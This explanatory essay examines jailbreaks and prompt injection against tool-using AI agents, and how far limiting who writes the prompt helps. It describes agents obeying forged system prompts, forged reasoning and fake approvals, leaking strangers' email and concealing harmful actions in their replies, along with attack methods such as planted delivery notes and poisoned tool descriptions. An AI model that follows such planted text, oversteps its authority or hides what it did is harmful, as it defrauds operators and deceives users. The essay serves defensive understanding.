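# Jailbreaks and prompt injection in tool-using AI agents, and what limiting who can write the prompt achieves

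## What an agent reads, and who can write it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, so its output can send an email, pay a refund or change a file. Attackers can misuse those tools in two main ways. They can jailbreak the model, by giving it input that gets it to do what its training or its deployer's rules forbid, or they can inject a prompt, by slipping their own instructions into the text the model works from. Many defences try to make the model better at resisting these attacks. Another approach leaves the model as it is and limits who can write into its prompt. Outsiders get no chat window, only the organisation that runs the agent writes instructions, and ordinary software builds each prompt from structured data. How much this achieves depends on where the agent's text comes from.

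### The loop

Take an online shop with a refund agent. The shop is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions (the system prompt). The agent reads the order record, the customer's message and the notes that the courier's drivers leave about deliveries. It can pay refunds and send email. A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken, and the run goes roughly like this:

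1. Software around the model gathers the system prompt, a description of each tool and the customer's message. Together they make up the context, which is all the text the model has to go on for this case.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the order lookup and the order number.
3. The software runs the lookup and appends the result to the context.
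4. The model runs again on the longer context and calls for the courier's notes, which the software appends as well.
5. The model runs once more. This time the output is a call that pays $40, or an email that turns the customer down.

The model produces text, and software acts on that text, so the model never contacts the bank directly. But the courier's notes from step 4 are in the context the model uses to produce the payment in step 5, so they can influence that payment. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the same cycle in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and warns that hostile input into the context could redirect the agent to actions an attacker has chosen. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) calls tool results a third channel, beside the system prompt and the user's turn, that an adversary can control. The tool descriptions from step 1 are another such channel.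 Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that a malicious description can bias an agent towards a compromised tool before any tool has run.

### One sequence of tokens

A programmer who builds such an agent sees separate messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. A library function joins the messages into one string, with markers to show where each role begins and ends, and cuts the string into tokens, the word fragments that models process. The model receives this string as a list of integers, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) stresses in *Prompt injection*, his series of posts on the subject. The role markers are also integers in that list.

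*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives the expected ranking of the roles: system instructions outrank user instructions, and those outrank anything that a tool or document brings in. So the refund agent should treat the courier's notes as information and never as instructions. Nothing built into the model enforces this ranking, so developers train models to follow it, for instance by showing them many documents that contain stray instructions and rewarding the responses that ignore them. *LTBD* (2026), which proposes specially trained markers to separate the text, acknowledges that structure alone does not ensure that a model respects the boundary.

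Databases can enforce a boundary between commands and data. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the value to the database separately, so that the engine never runs the value as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

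The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same view in December 2025. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Training a model to favour instructions, or highlighting the data for it, adds that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He thinks prompt injection may never be fixed in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

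In the models studied in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), training had not made role tags as reliable as a wall, because the way text sounded could outweigh its tag. The researchers built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on the same web text wrapped in different role tags, so the probes could learn only from the tags. They then put a short conversation about gardening, including passages of the model's own reasoning, entirely inside user tags. The reasoning passages still registered as reasoning at 85%, and as user text at only 2%.

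That is one transcript on one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

The habit still gives some protection. In a further test, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. Most of the models tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, obeyed in 0–2% of runs (gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%). When the researchers added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70%. The ranking therefore mostly held against a plain command but often failed against a disguised one. This is roughly what one would expect of learned behaviour, whereas a parameterised query would treat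 the text as data however it was disguised.

### What an attack success rate counts

These percentages are attack success rates, meaning successful attacks divided by attacks tried. Interpreting them requires knowing what each study counted. Ye and colleagues counted single runs of the agent, and an attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models against injection, counted tasks and gave the attacker 800 attempts at each one. The same agent can have very different rates under the two counts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the rate is 1% when counted by single attempts and 1 − 0.99^800, or about 99.97%, when counted by tasks with 800 attempts each.

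Whether the attacker has studied the defence matters just as much. An adaptive attack is one designed or refined against the particular defence under test. Chen and colleagues say that fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign, until then the best-defended model, succeeded at single-digit rates in its own paper, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the 800-attempt test on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, attacks succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their own model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Better training clearly helps a lot here. Whether 8.8% is tolerable depends on what the agent can do, and it is harder to tolerate in an agent that pays out money.

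### Jailbreak, direct injection, indirect injection

The company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the weakness now called prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence containing a command, would follow the command instead of translating the sentence. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection (a Twitter user had suggested the same phrase in May). In those examples the attacker typed directly into the application. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker puts the text somewhere the model will read it.

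People have used the words loosely ever since. Willison uses "jailbreaking" only for attacks on the safety filters built into a model, and "prompt injection" only for attacks on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. NIST instead classifies attacks by the attacker's position. When the attacker is the system's main user, NIST calls the attack a direct prompting attack, a category that includes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections.

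Here, "jailbreak" describes an input by the rule it breaks, whether that rule comes from the model's training or from the operator. "Injection" describes an input by the route by which it reaches the agent. A direct prompt injection is an attempt to override the operator's instructions through the message channel. An indirect prompt injection consists of instructions planted in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file. One message can therefore be both a jailbreak and an injection, as most disputed cases are.

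A customer wants a refund on a lamp he bought 90 days ago, but the shop's limit is 30 days. He is an outside user, someone who can send the agent messages but does not work for the shop. He repeatedly tells the agent that the limit no longer applies to him, and it eventually pays the refund. This is direct injection because he tried to displace the operator's instruction from inside the chat. It is also a jailbreak in the wide sense because the refund breaks the operator's rule. It is not a jailbreak in Willison's narrower sense, because the refund breaks no policy of the company that made the model. If the customer had instead lied and said that the lamp arrived broken, the case would be neither injection nor a jailbreak, because the agent would have applied the right rule to a false fact, as a human clerk might well have done.

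Suppose a customer gets the same agent to write instructions for making a weapon, something its maker trained it to refuse. This is a jailbreak by any definition. It need not be an injection, because the shop's prompt probably never mentions weapons, so the customer has no operator instruction to override. If his message imitates a system prompt, though, Ye and colleagues would count it as an injection too. The agent runs no tools and issues no refund. Willison says the usual damage from a jailbreak like this is an embarrassing screenshot.

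The supplier sends the shop an invoice containing a hidden instruction for any AI system to forward the shop's customer list to him. An agent in the accounts department opens the invoice because an employee asked it to. The supplier is a third party who never talks to the agent but can place text where the agent will read it. This is indirect injection, and the employee using the agent is honest. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing jailbreaks and direct injection to a malicious user and indirect injection to a malicious environment.

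Models also aren't trained to refuse to forward a file, since agents do it routinely. A filter trained on jailbreaks may therefore block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an instruction to email the sales figures to a stranger. Willison warns buyers of security products about this problem.

The supplier can also attack without a hidden instruction. Girrens and Wang describe an invoice that contains both a hidden instruction and an attacker's bank account number, and they note that the account number can cause harm by itself. The agent follows its plan exactly but pays the wrong party, and a defence that looks only for planted instructions would miss the attack.

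### Who writes the refund agent's context

For each input to the refund agent, we need to know who can write it and how much freedom the writer has. A typed field accepts only values of a set kind, such as a number, a date or one item from a list, while a free-text field accepts any wording.

| Input | Who can write it | Free text? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Yes |
| Tool names and descriptions | The shop, or the maker of an outside tool | Yes |
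| Customer's message | The customer | Yes |
| Order record: number, date, amount, status | The shop's software | No, typed fields |
| Order record: delivery instructions | The customer, at checkout | Yes |
| Courier's notes | The courier's staff | Yes |

Untrusted text is any text in the context that an attacker could have written or altered. Here that covers the customer's message, the delivery instructions, the courier's notes and the description of any tool the shop got from somebody else. David C describes the worst case as whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The shop should therefore ask whether it would let each person in the middle column issue refunds, which it would not let a courier do.

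The defence changes the table in two ways. The shop can close the chat, which deletes the row for the customer's message. It can also have software write the prompt from a template, which is fixed wording with slots that the software fills in for each run. The customer then picks "arrived damaged" from a list on a web form, and the model receives the shop's sentence with that value in the slot. Typed slots, which accept only certain kinds of value, restrict what the remaining writers can put in the prompt. A shop can easily make one change without the other, for example by closing the chat but pasting the courier's notes whole into the template.

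If outsiders lose the chat window and software writes the prompt, the customer who argued his way past the 30-day limit can no longer argue in the chat, but the driver can still type whatever he likes.

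## How outside users jailbreak an agent they can talk to

A customer chatting with the refund agent can only type messages. He can't edit the system prompt, alter the order record or call the payment tool. But his messages go into the same sequence of tokens as the text he can't change, so he can try to write something that passes for text from a more trusted source. If that fails, he can argue with the agent until it gives in. Both methods work often enough to be a problem for operators. In some of the best-known incidents, the attackers may have needed neither, because the tool behind the agent would have carried out anyone's request.

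### Text that passes for something else

The simplest disguise is to format a message like a system prompt, with new instructions that either add an exception to one of the operator's rules or replace the rules. This was among the most common strategies in the public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and some version of it worked against every model in the contest. Models have learned in training to treat text in this format as having the operator's authority, but anyone can copy the format.

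That explanation is probably incomplete. Ye and colleagues used role probes and found that a token registered as system text mainly when it came early in the context. Adding genuine system tags later made no difference. This suggests that a forged system prompt in the middle of a chat shouldn't register as system text. But the later parts of a long genuine system prompt also register weakly, so the forgery may succeed partly because the rules it displaces already had only a weak influence on the model.

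Claims about who was speaking changed the probes' readings. The researchers put one command into web pages under 212 different framings, some of which simply declared that the text came from the user. Those declarations made up 24% of the framings, but all of the top 5% when the researchers ranked framings by how strongly the command registered as the user's own.

A subtler disguise imitates the model's own reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer and are trained to act on its conclusions, so an attacker can supply a passage in the same style that concludes the request is allowed. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models using StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, with one message per request and no retries. The models had complied with only 0–4% of requests when attackers asked outright or used standard jailbreaks (the figures for standard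 jailbreaks come from OpenAI's own documents). With forged reasoning attached, the rate passed 80% on three of the models and reached 17–52% on the GPT-5 family.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Some of the forgeries gave deliberately absurd reasons, such as that the request was fine because of the colour of the user's shirt. Those worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible reasons. The researchers then had another model reword the forgeries to keep the argument but make the phrasing unlike the target model's reasoning, and success fell from 61% to 10%. These results suggest that the models treated the passage as a decision already made rather than weighing the case for compliance. The probes support this interpretation, since forged reasoning registered as reasoning at 79% on average and genuine reasoning at 68%.

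These models date from 2025, the probes ran only on four open models of modest size, and newer models may well have learned to recognise this trick. This would fit Ye and colleagues' argument that models resist injection mostly by recognising attacks seen in training, which gives each new disguise an initial advantage. Training a model to distrust anything that reads like reasoning would also make it distrust its own reasoning, which reads the same way.

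Other attackers lie about the situation instead of challenging the rules. They claim that a new session has begun with different settings, or that the user is now a manager or a tester. A human clerk could check the name on the account or call a supervisor. The agent has only the text in its context, where a false statement about the session can look just like a true one. An operator can have software record the customer's real status where the customer can't change it, but the model still has to follow that record rather than the customer's later claim.

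Forged tool results exploit the agent's need to trust its lookups, which are how it learns about orders and accounts. A message made to resemble a lookup's output can supply a false fact, such as an approval that nobody gave. Sometimes an attacker can make the real tool return the forgery. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a case in which an agent passed an offer number from the customer to the company's server without any check. An attacker could therefore point the lookup at a file he had uploaded, and the agent read a discount code from it. The result came from a genuine tool call with the correct role marker, so even a model that tracked roles perfectly would have accepted it.

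### Wearing the agent down

An attacker can persuade an agent gradually without disguising the request. Each reply the agent gives becomes part of the context for its next one, so the attacker can build on a small concession made early in the chat. They can also learn from each refusal, rephrase and try again.

Persuasion works particularly well against business rules. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker, built at IBM Research, that poses as a customer and tries to get around rules such as refund eligibility. It plans its arguments around the policy, and it outperformed stock jailbreak prompts, emotional manipulation and coercion. Several simple defences gave only partial protection. This makes sense, because a refund agent would be useless if it refused every request, the way a model can learn to refuse nearly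 every request for a weapon recipe. It has to decide whether each customer qualifies, and the customer can argue about that.

*AJAR* (2026) tests three published methods for jailbreaking a model over many turns, with and without tools. With tools, the success rate fell from 91.0% to 78.0% for Crescendo and from 76.0% to 55.5% for X-Teaming, but rose slightly for ActorAttack, from 51.0% to 56.0%. The steepest falls came in the categories of attack that depend on a long build-up. Tools therefore seem to hinder some gradual persuasion, though all three methods still succeeded more than half the time with tools.

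### Meta's support assistant

Stories about companies' jailbroken chatbots need checking. Fast Company reported that a McDonald's chatbot jailbreak that went viral in April 2026 was fabricated. The attack on Meta's support assistant that spring, however, is supported by the company's own legal notices.

Meta launched the assistant in March 2026, partly to help people regain access to their Instagram accounts. From about 17 April until Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, attackers used it to take over other people's accounts. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* describes videos of attackers using a VPN to appear to be in the same area as the account's owner, then asking the chatbot to link the account to their own email address. The system sent a password reset link to that address. Unless the owner had turned on two-factor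 authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, the attacker could set a new password and log in. The stolen accounts included the dormant Obama White House page and that of a senior US Space Force official.

The number of affected accounts is usually given as 20,225. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives this as a minimum, but The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* points out that Meta calls it an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password through the tool may have been the real owners.

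Security experts told Reuters that attackers had persuaded Meta's AI chatbot to reset credentials without checking identity, and they classed the attack as prompt injection (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Meta gave a different account in its filing with Maine's attorney general, and repeated the wording in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general. Meta said that the AI tool worked as intended, and that because of a bug in a separate code path, the system did not properly check whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account.

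Meta has an obvious motive to blame a missing check in ordinary code, which is less embarrassing than an AI product that is easily tricked. It is also strange to write that a recovery tool "functioned as intended" when it gave strangers access to thousands of accounts. But Meta's explanation fits what outsiders saw. According to Help Net Security, the videos show a request and no elaborate trick, and Whittaker also writes that the hackers got the code sent to their own address simply by asking.

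Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on what Meta had told the model. If its instructions said to refuse unfamiliar addresses, the attackers persuaded it to break a rule. If the instructions left that check to the code, the attackers didn't override any instruction, and the case is like that of the customer who lies about a broken lamp.

By Meta's account of the bug, even a jailbreak-proof model, one that never breaks its operator's rules, would have let the attacker take the account. The attacker says he is locked out and gives an address. The model calls the recovery tool with that address, as it would for an honest customer, and the tool sends the link. None of these steps breaks a rule. The model would have stopped the attack only if Meta had let it see the address on file and told it to compare the two.

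If Meta had repaired the check, the tool would have rejected the attacker's address, however gullible the chatbot was and however often it called the tool. Meta says it will make this repair before it relaunches the assistant. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift had identified much the same fault. Reuters quoted him as saying that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

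Closing the chat would not have been enough either. If Meta had replaced the chatbot with a web form connected to the same code, the attackers could have typed in their email address, which was valid but belonged to the wrong person.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's shop-keeping agent is an example of persuasion working without the help of a broken check. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, was told to make a profit. It could research products, request stock, talk to customers over Slack and change the prices at the checkout. Its customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

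According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's first post on the shop, Claudius refused customers' orders for sensitive items and wouldn't explain how to make harmful substances. But customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned the sense of a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

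So the model followed the rules from its training but dropped the operator's instruction to make money when anyone asked nicely. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Training a model against generosity in general is much harder than training it to refuse requests for poison recipes, because in most of its jobs people want something close to generosity.

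In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Anthropic install a version of its agent Claudius in the newsroom. Joanna Stern, who ran the experiment for the paper, describes it in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. The paper then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

One reporter, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince the agent, Claudius, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced a free-for-all, meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius made everything in the shop free. Around then, it also agreed to buy wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, then gave them all away, and the shop's losses passed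 $1,000.

Anthropic sent a second version with a newer model and a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash that played the chief executive. For a while Claudius refused price cuts again. Long then gave Claudius a forged document about the company's legal status and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. In the minutes, the board suspended the chief executive's approval powers. Claudius passed the documents on to Seymour Cash, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

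Long's first attack was slow persuasion, and Barry's was a false claim about the rules. The forged minutes were a more elaborate version of that false claim. The journalists were playing a game at Anthropic's invitation, and most shops don't have 70 customers with so much time and a professional interest in getting people to talk. Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers get. He and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history may have made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. Still, an agent open to the public will eventually meet someone as persistent as Long who has more to gain.

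In its own offices, Anthropic did reduce the shop's losses. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), attributes much of the improvement to better tools and mandatory procedures. Claudius now had to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. Some of the improvement came from the customers, who had begun to tire of haggling.

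After Seymour Cash began supervising Claudius, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared blind spots. A user who can persuade an agent therefore has a fair chance of persuading a supervisor that runs on the same model, particularly when the agent relays the argument.

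Most of these changes corrected ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic says it added no new defences against jailbreaks. People in the office also kept fooling the agent. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, a member of staff claimed without evidence to speak for an entire part of the company, and Claudius then announced that one of the humans had won the job itself. The people running the project had to step in.

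The newsroom's checkout also accepted a price of zero once Claudius had set it. Software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented this no matter how many people in the newsroom tried to talk Claudius into it, though it would also have blocked occasional clearance sales.

### Agents that serve whoever asks

Claudius was entitled to set prices, and its customers influenced how it used that power. Other agents use their owner's powers on behalf of someone else. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account and free use of its own virtual machine, and people other than the owner could message it on the chat service Discord. The agents did most of what these strangers asked, including running commands and handing over files, as long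 as the request didn't look openly harmful.

One of the researchers got an agent called Ash to give him other people's email. He had a real problem with a lost message, and he turned down each remedy Ash offered. He accused Ash of a breach of privacy, and it apologised. He also told it that time was short. Then he asked for a list of recent messages, in a precise format, so he could look for the lost one himself. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and then sent the full text of nine emails when he asked for it.

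Another agent refused when someone asked directly for the social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number, the bank account details or the medical information. The refusal seems to have depended on how the request sounded. None of the agent's tools showed whether the person asking had any right to the owner's mail.

The setup made failure likely. The agents ran on a framework called OpenClaw, whose security advice warns against giving untrusted people direct access to a channel like Discord. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their setup went against this advice. They also say that they were looking for examples, not estimating how often agents fail. Their cases show that agents running capable models can fail this way, but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

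Security practitioners have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, Beede reports this problem in two agents that a company had deployed. The agents acted through service accounts with broad powers, so each request ran with the agent's permissions, regardless of what the requester was allowed to do. An employee could therefore get more through such an agent than directly from the systems behind it, without having to persuade the agent of anything.

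Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, presented tests of customer-service agents at the same conference. The tests earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe successful attacks but don't say how many agents resisted them, so these examples also don't show how common the flaws are.

Several of the flaws hardly involved the model. Even a model with flawless judgement would have had the wrong information about who the customer was. Some agents accepted an email as a customer's because it showed the customer's address as the sender, which an attacker can fake. They then looked up bills or edited the profile for the attacker, if they could do those things. In another test, the attacker wrote from his own address in an unusual form that the mail system and the account lookup interpreted differently,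 and the company's server returned someone else's profile. One agent limited the number of guesses at a security code, but the attacker got three more by slightly changing how he wrote the email address.

In an example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, an attacker wrote an email that appeared to quote an earlier reply from the support team approving a refund. The support software displayed the quoted lines as a real message from the company, so the agent took them for an internal approval and paid out $4,200. A more suspicious model might have caught the forgery, but a refund tool that checked the company's own records for the approval would have blocked the payment however convincing the email was.

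## How instructions reach an agent that no outsider can talk to

Suppose the shop closes the chat and has software write each prompt from a template. The refund agent still reads the courier's notes to find out what happened to each parcel, and a dishonest driver can put instructions in those notes.

### From a delivery note to a payment

A driver delivers a $900 coffee machine to a friend, and they agree to split the refund. The shop normally requires photographs before refunding anything that expensive.

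1. The driver types a delivery note. It opens with an ordinary line about where he left the parcel. The rest imitates the shop's refund procedure, with an exemption from photographs for this order and a suggested wording for the agent's daily report.
2. A week later the friend picks "arrived damaged" on the web form. Software puts that value into the template and starts the agent. So far the shop has written every sentence in the prompt.
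3. The model calls the courier lookup. Software fetches the note and appends all of it to the context, tagged as a tool result.
4. The model runs again on the longer context. If it treats the note as information about a delivery, the attack fails here. If it takes the driver's sentences for the shop's procedure, it outputs a call that refunds $900.
5. The payment tool finds a real order and an amount no higher than the price, so it pays.
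6. The model writes its daily report for the shop's staff. It uses the driver's wording, and the coffee machine appears as a routine refund for damage.

The friend's form contributed one harmless value, but some attacks may work without any direct input from a user, as Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

The false report in step 6 lets the driver do it again next week. Someone at the shop could find out from the run's log, which contains both the note and the payment, but according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

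### Who can write to what an agent reads

The refund agent reads only a few sources. Other agents read many more, and the people who can write to each source are often not those an operator would think of first.

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment, review or advert there |
| Email | Anyone who has the address |
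| Documents and invoices | Whoever supplied or edited the file |
| A code project's introductory page (README) | The project's maintainers |
| Bug reports, proposed changes and comments on a public code project | Usually anyone with an account on the site |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever makes the tool or runs the server that supplies it |
| Stored memory | The agent, from anything it read in earlier runs |

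The two rows on code projects follow a distinction that *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) draws for projects on GitHub. Maintainers write the README, which visitors' agents read. Strangers write bug reports, which the maintainers' own agents read, often with access to the project's code or passwords. An attack in a bug report therefore threatens the project itself.

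A person checking these sources may not see the planted text. GitHub never displays a certain kind of comment in its pages, but an agent that receives the raw text receives the comment too. On the web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70% of planted instructions sat in parts of the page that a browser never shows.

Memory is the input whose possible writers are hardest to identify. Some agents save notes from one run and load them in the next, so an instruction that gets into the notes can reach the agent again long after the page that carried it is gone. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. For an agent with memory, the possible writers include everyone who could write to any of its sources in the past.

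### Poisoned tool descriptions

The driver had to wait for the agent to look up his note, but an attacker who controls a tool's description has text in the agent's context from the start of the run to the end.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, describe an agent's choice of its next action as

a_t ~ π(m_t, {d_κ})

Here a_t is the action at step t, π is the model, m_t is the record of the run so far, and {d_κ} is the set of descriptions of all available tools. Because every choice depends on the whole set, changing one tool's description can change how the agent uses another tool, even if the first tool's code is unchanged.

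In one example, a banking assistant has tools for checking identity, moving money, sending email and backing up account details. The attacker controls only the description of the backup tool, and adds a false rule that the account details must be emailed to him before any transfer. When a user asks to move $5,000 between two accounts, the agent checks the user's identity, emails the details to the attacker and moves the money. It never calls the backup tool, so someone who investigated only the tools it used would find nothing wrong with them.

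Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using 97 tasks and 76 tools. They poisoned about 40% of the tools in each group, choosing ones that agents rarely use, and tried to trigger actions such as sending money to the attacker. They tested five existing defences, ranging from a reminder in the system prompt to software that restricts tool calls. These helped somewhat, but the attack still succeeded fairly often. The agents also still completed most of their users' tasks, so users had little reason to suspect an attack. The researchers' own defence splits the tools into two sets and has the model plan with each set separately, which cuts the link between a poisoned description and its target. In their tests, this reduced the attack's success rate to a negligible level.

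GPT-4o is an old model, and an attacker who gets a single bad tool into an agent controls far less than 40% of the tool descriptions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either of those. Closing the chat and using a template don't protect the refund agent from a tool description that somebody else wrote. The shop could keep the outsider's wording out of the context by writing its own descriptions for outside tools, but someone would have to keep them up to date.

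### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Whether the driver gets his money depends mostly on whether the model follows the note in step 4. The largest public test of this is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool. AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped with it. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report rates for 37 of the scenarios, leaving out four from an opening round.

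Each scenario began partway through a conversation and ended with a tool result, file or web page that the participant could partly write. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The participant writes the body of a marketing email and wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In other scenarios, agents edited code or operated a computer through screenshots.

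A harmful action was usually not enough to win. The agent's final reply also had to hide it, as in step 6 of the driver's attack. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment and sometimes for other things, such as misleading the user. (Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of these checks.)

Every model failed at least some of the time. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

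The reported rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the agent's reply hides the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action about 16% of the time, but hid it in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in about a quarter of the cases where it took the action. The headline rates therefore understate the risk for an operator who would object to a payment to a stranger even if the agent disclosed it.

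Successes grew roughly in line with attempts against every model, without the flattening that would suggest participants were running out of weak points. Attacks on the best-defended model succeeded about once in 200 attempts (0.5%), and were still doing so at the end. This doesn't prove that the supply of different attacks is endless, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and a participant who found a working attack could change a few words and score again. One family of 63 near-identical attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

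After the contest, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the account by the American institute CAISI, highlights the same one-way pattern. An attacker targeting a company that runs a cheap model can therefore develop a note against a strong model he has access to, then plant it with a fair chance that it will work on an agent he has never seen.

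Participants had a much easier task than the driver, though. They saw the whole conversation before writing anything and knew the exact tool call they had to cause. They also watched the agent's responses and could revise an attack before submitting it for judging. A driver would have to guess most of this. The organisers had also asked for vendors' filters to be switched off, and ten of the 13 models ran without written-out reasoning. That may have made some difference. Of the rerun attacks, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst even with its reasoning on.

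For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks. The warning is right, but "upper bound" seems too strong, because the rates reflect only what these participants managed in three weeks, and a more capable attacker could do better.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

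Models have improved a lot since the contest. The rerun attacks had a 16% success rate against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help make them more robust, so the low rates might partly reflect training against similar attacks.

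Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives separate figures for a benchmark that allows the attacker 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate. Failed attempts therefore seem to cluster, and a model that resists once in some situation will probably resist there again. This is mildly good news for operators, and a reason not to trust calculations that treat attempts as independent.

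Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that work together to find text that gets a model to follow planted instructions. It reliably got models to follow instructions in a tool's output, including models that had looked robust against the Arena's attacks. The planted text asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a suspicious payment, and Google's additional protections around Gemini were off. Still, every model's resistance fell considerably as the attacker became more capable. Because the attackers are language models, progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

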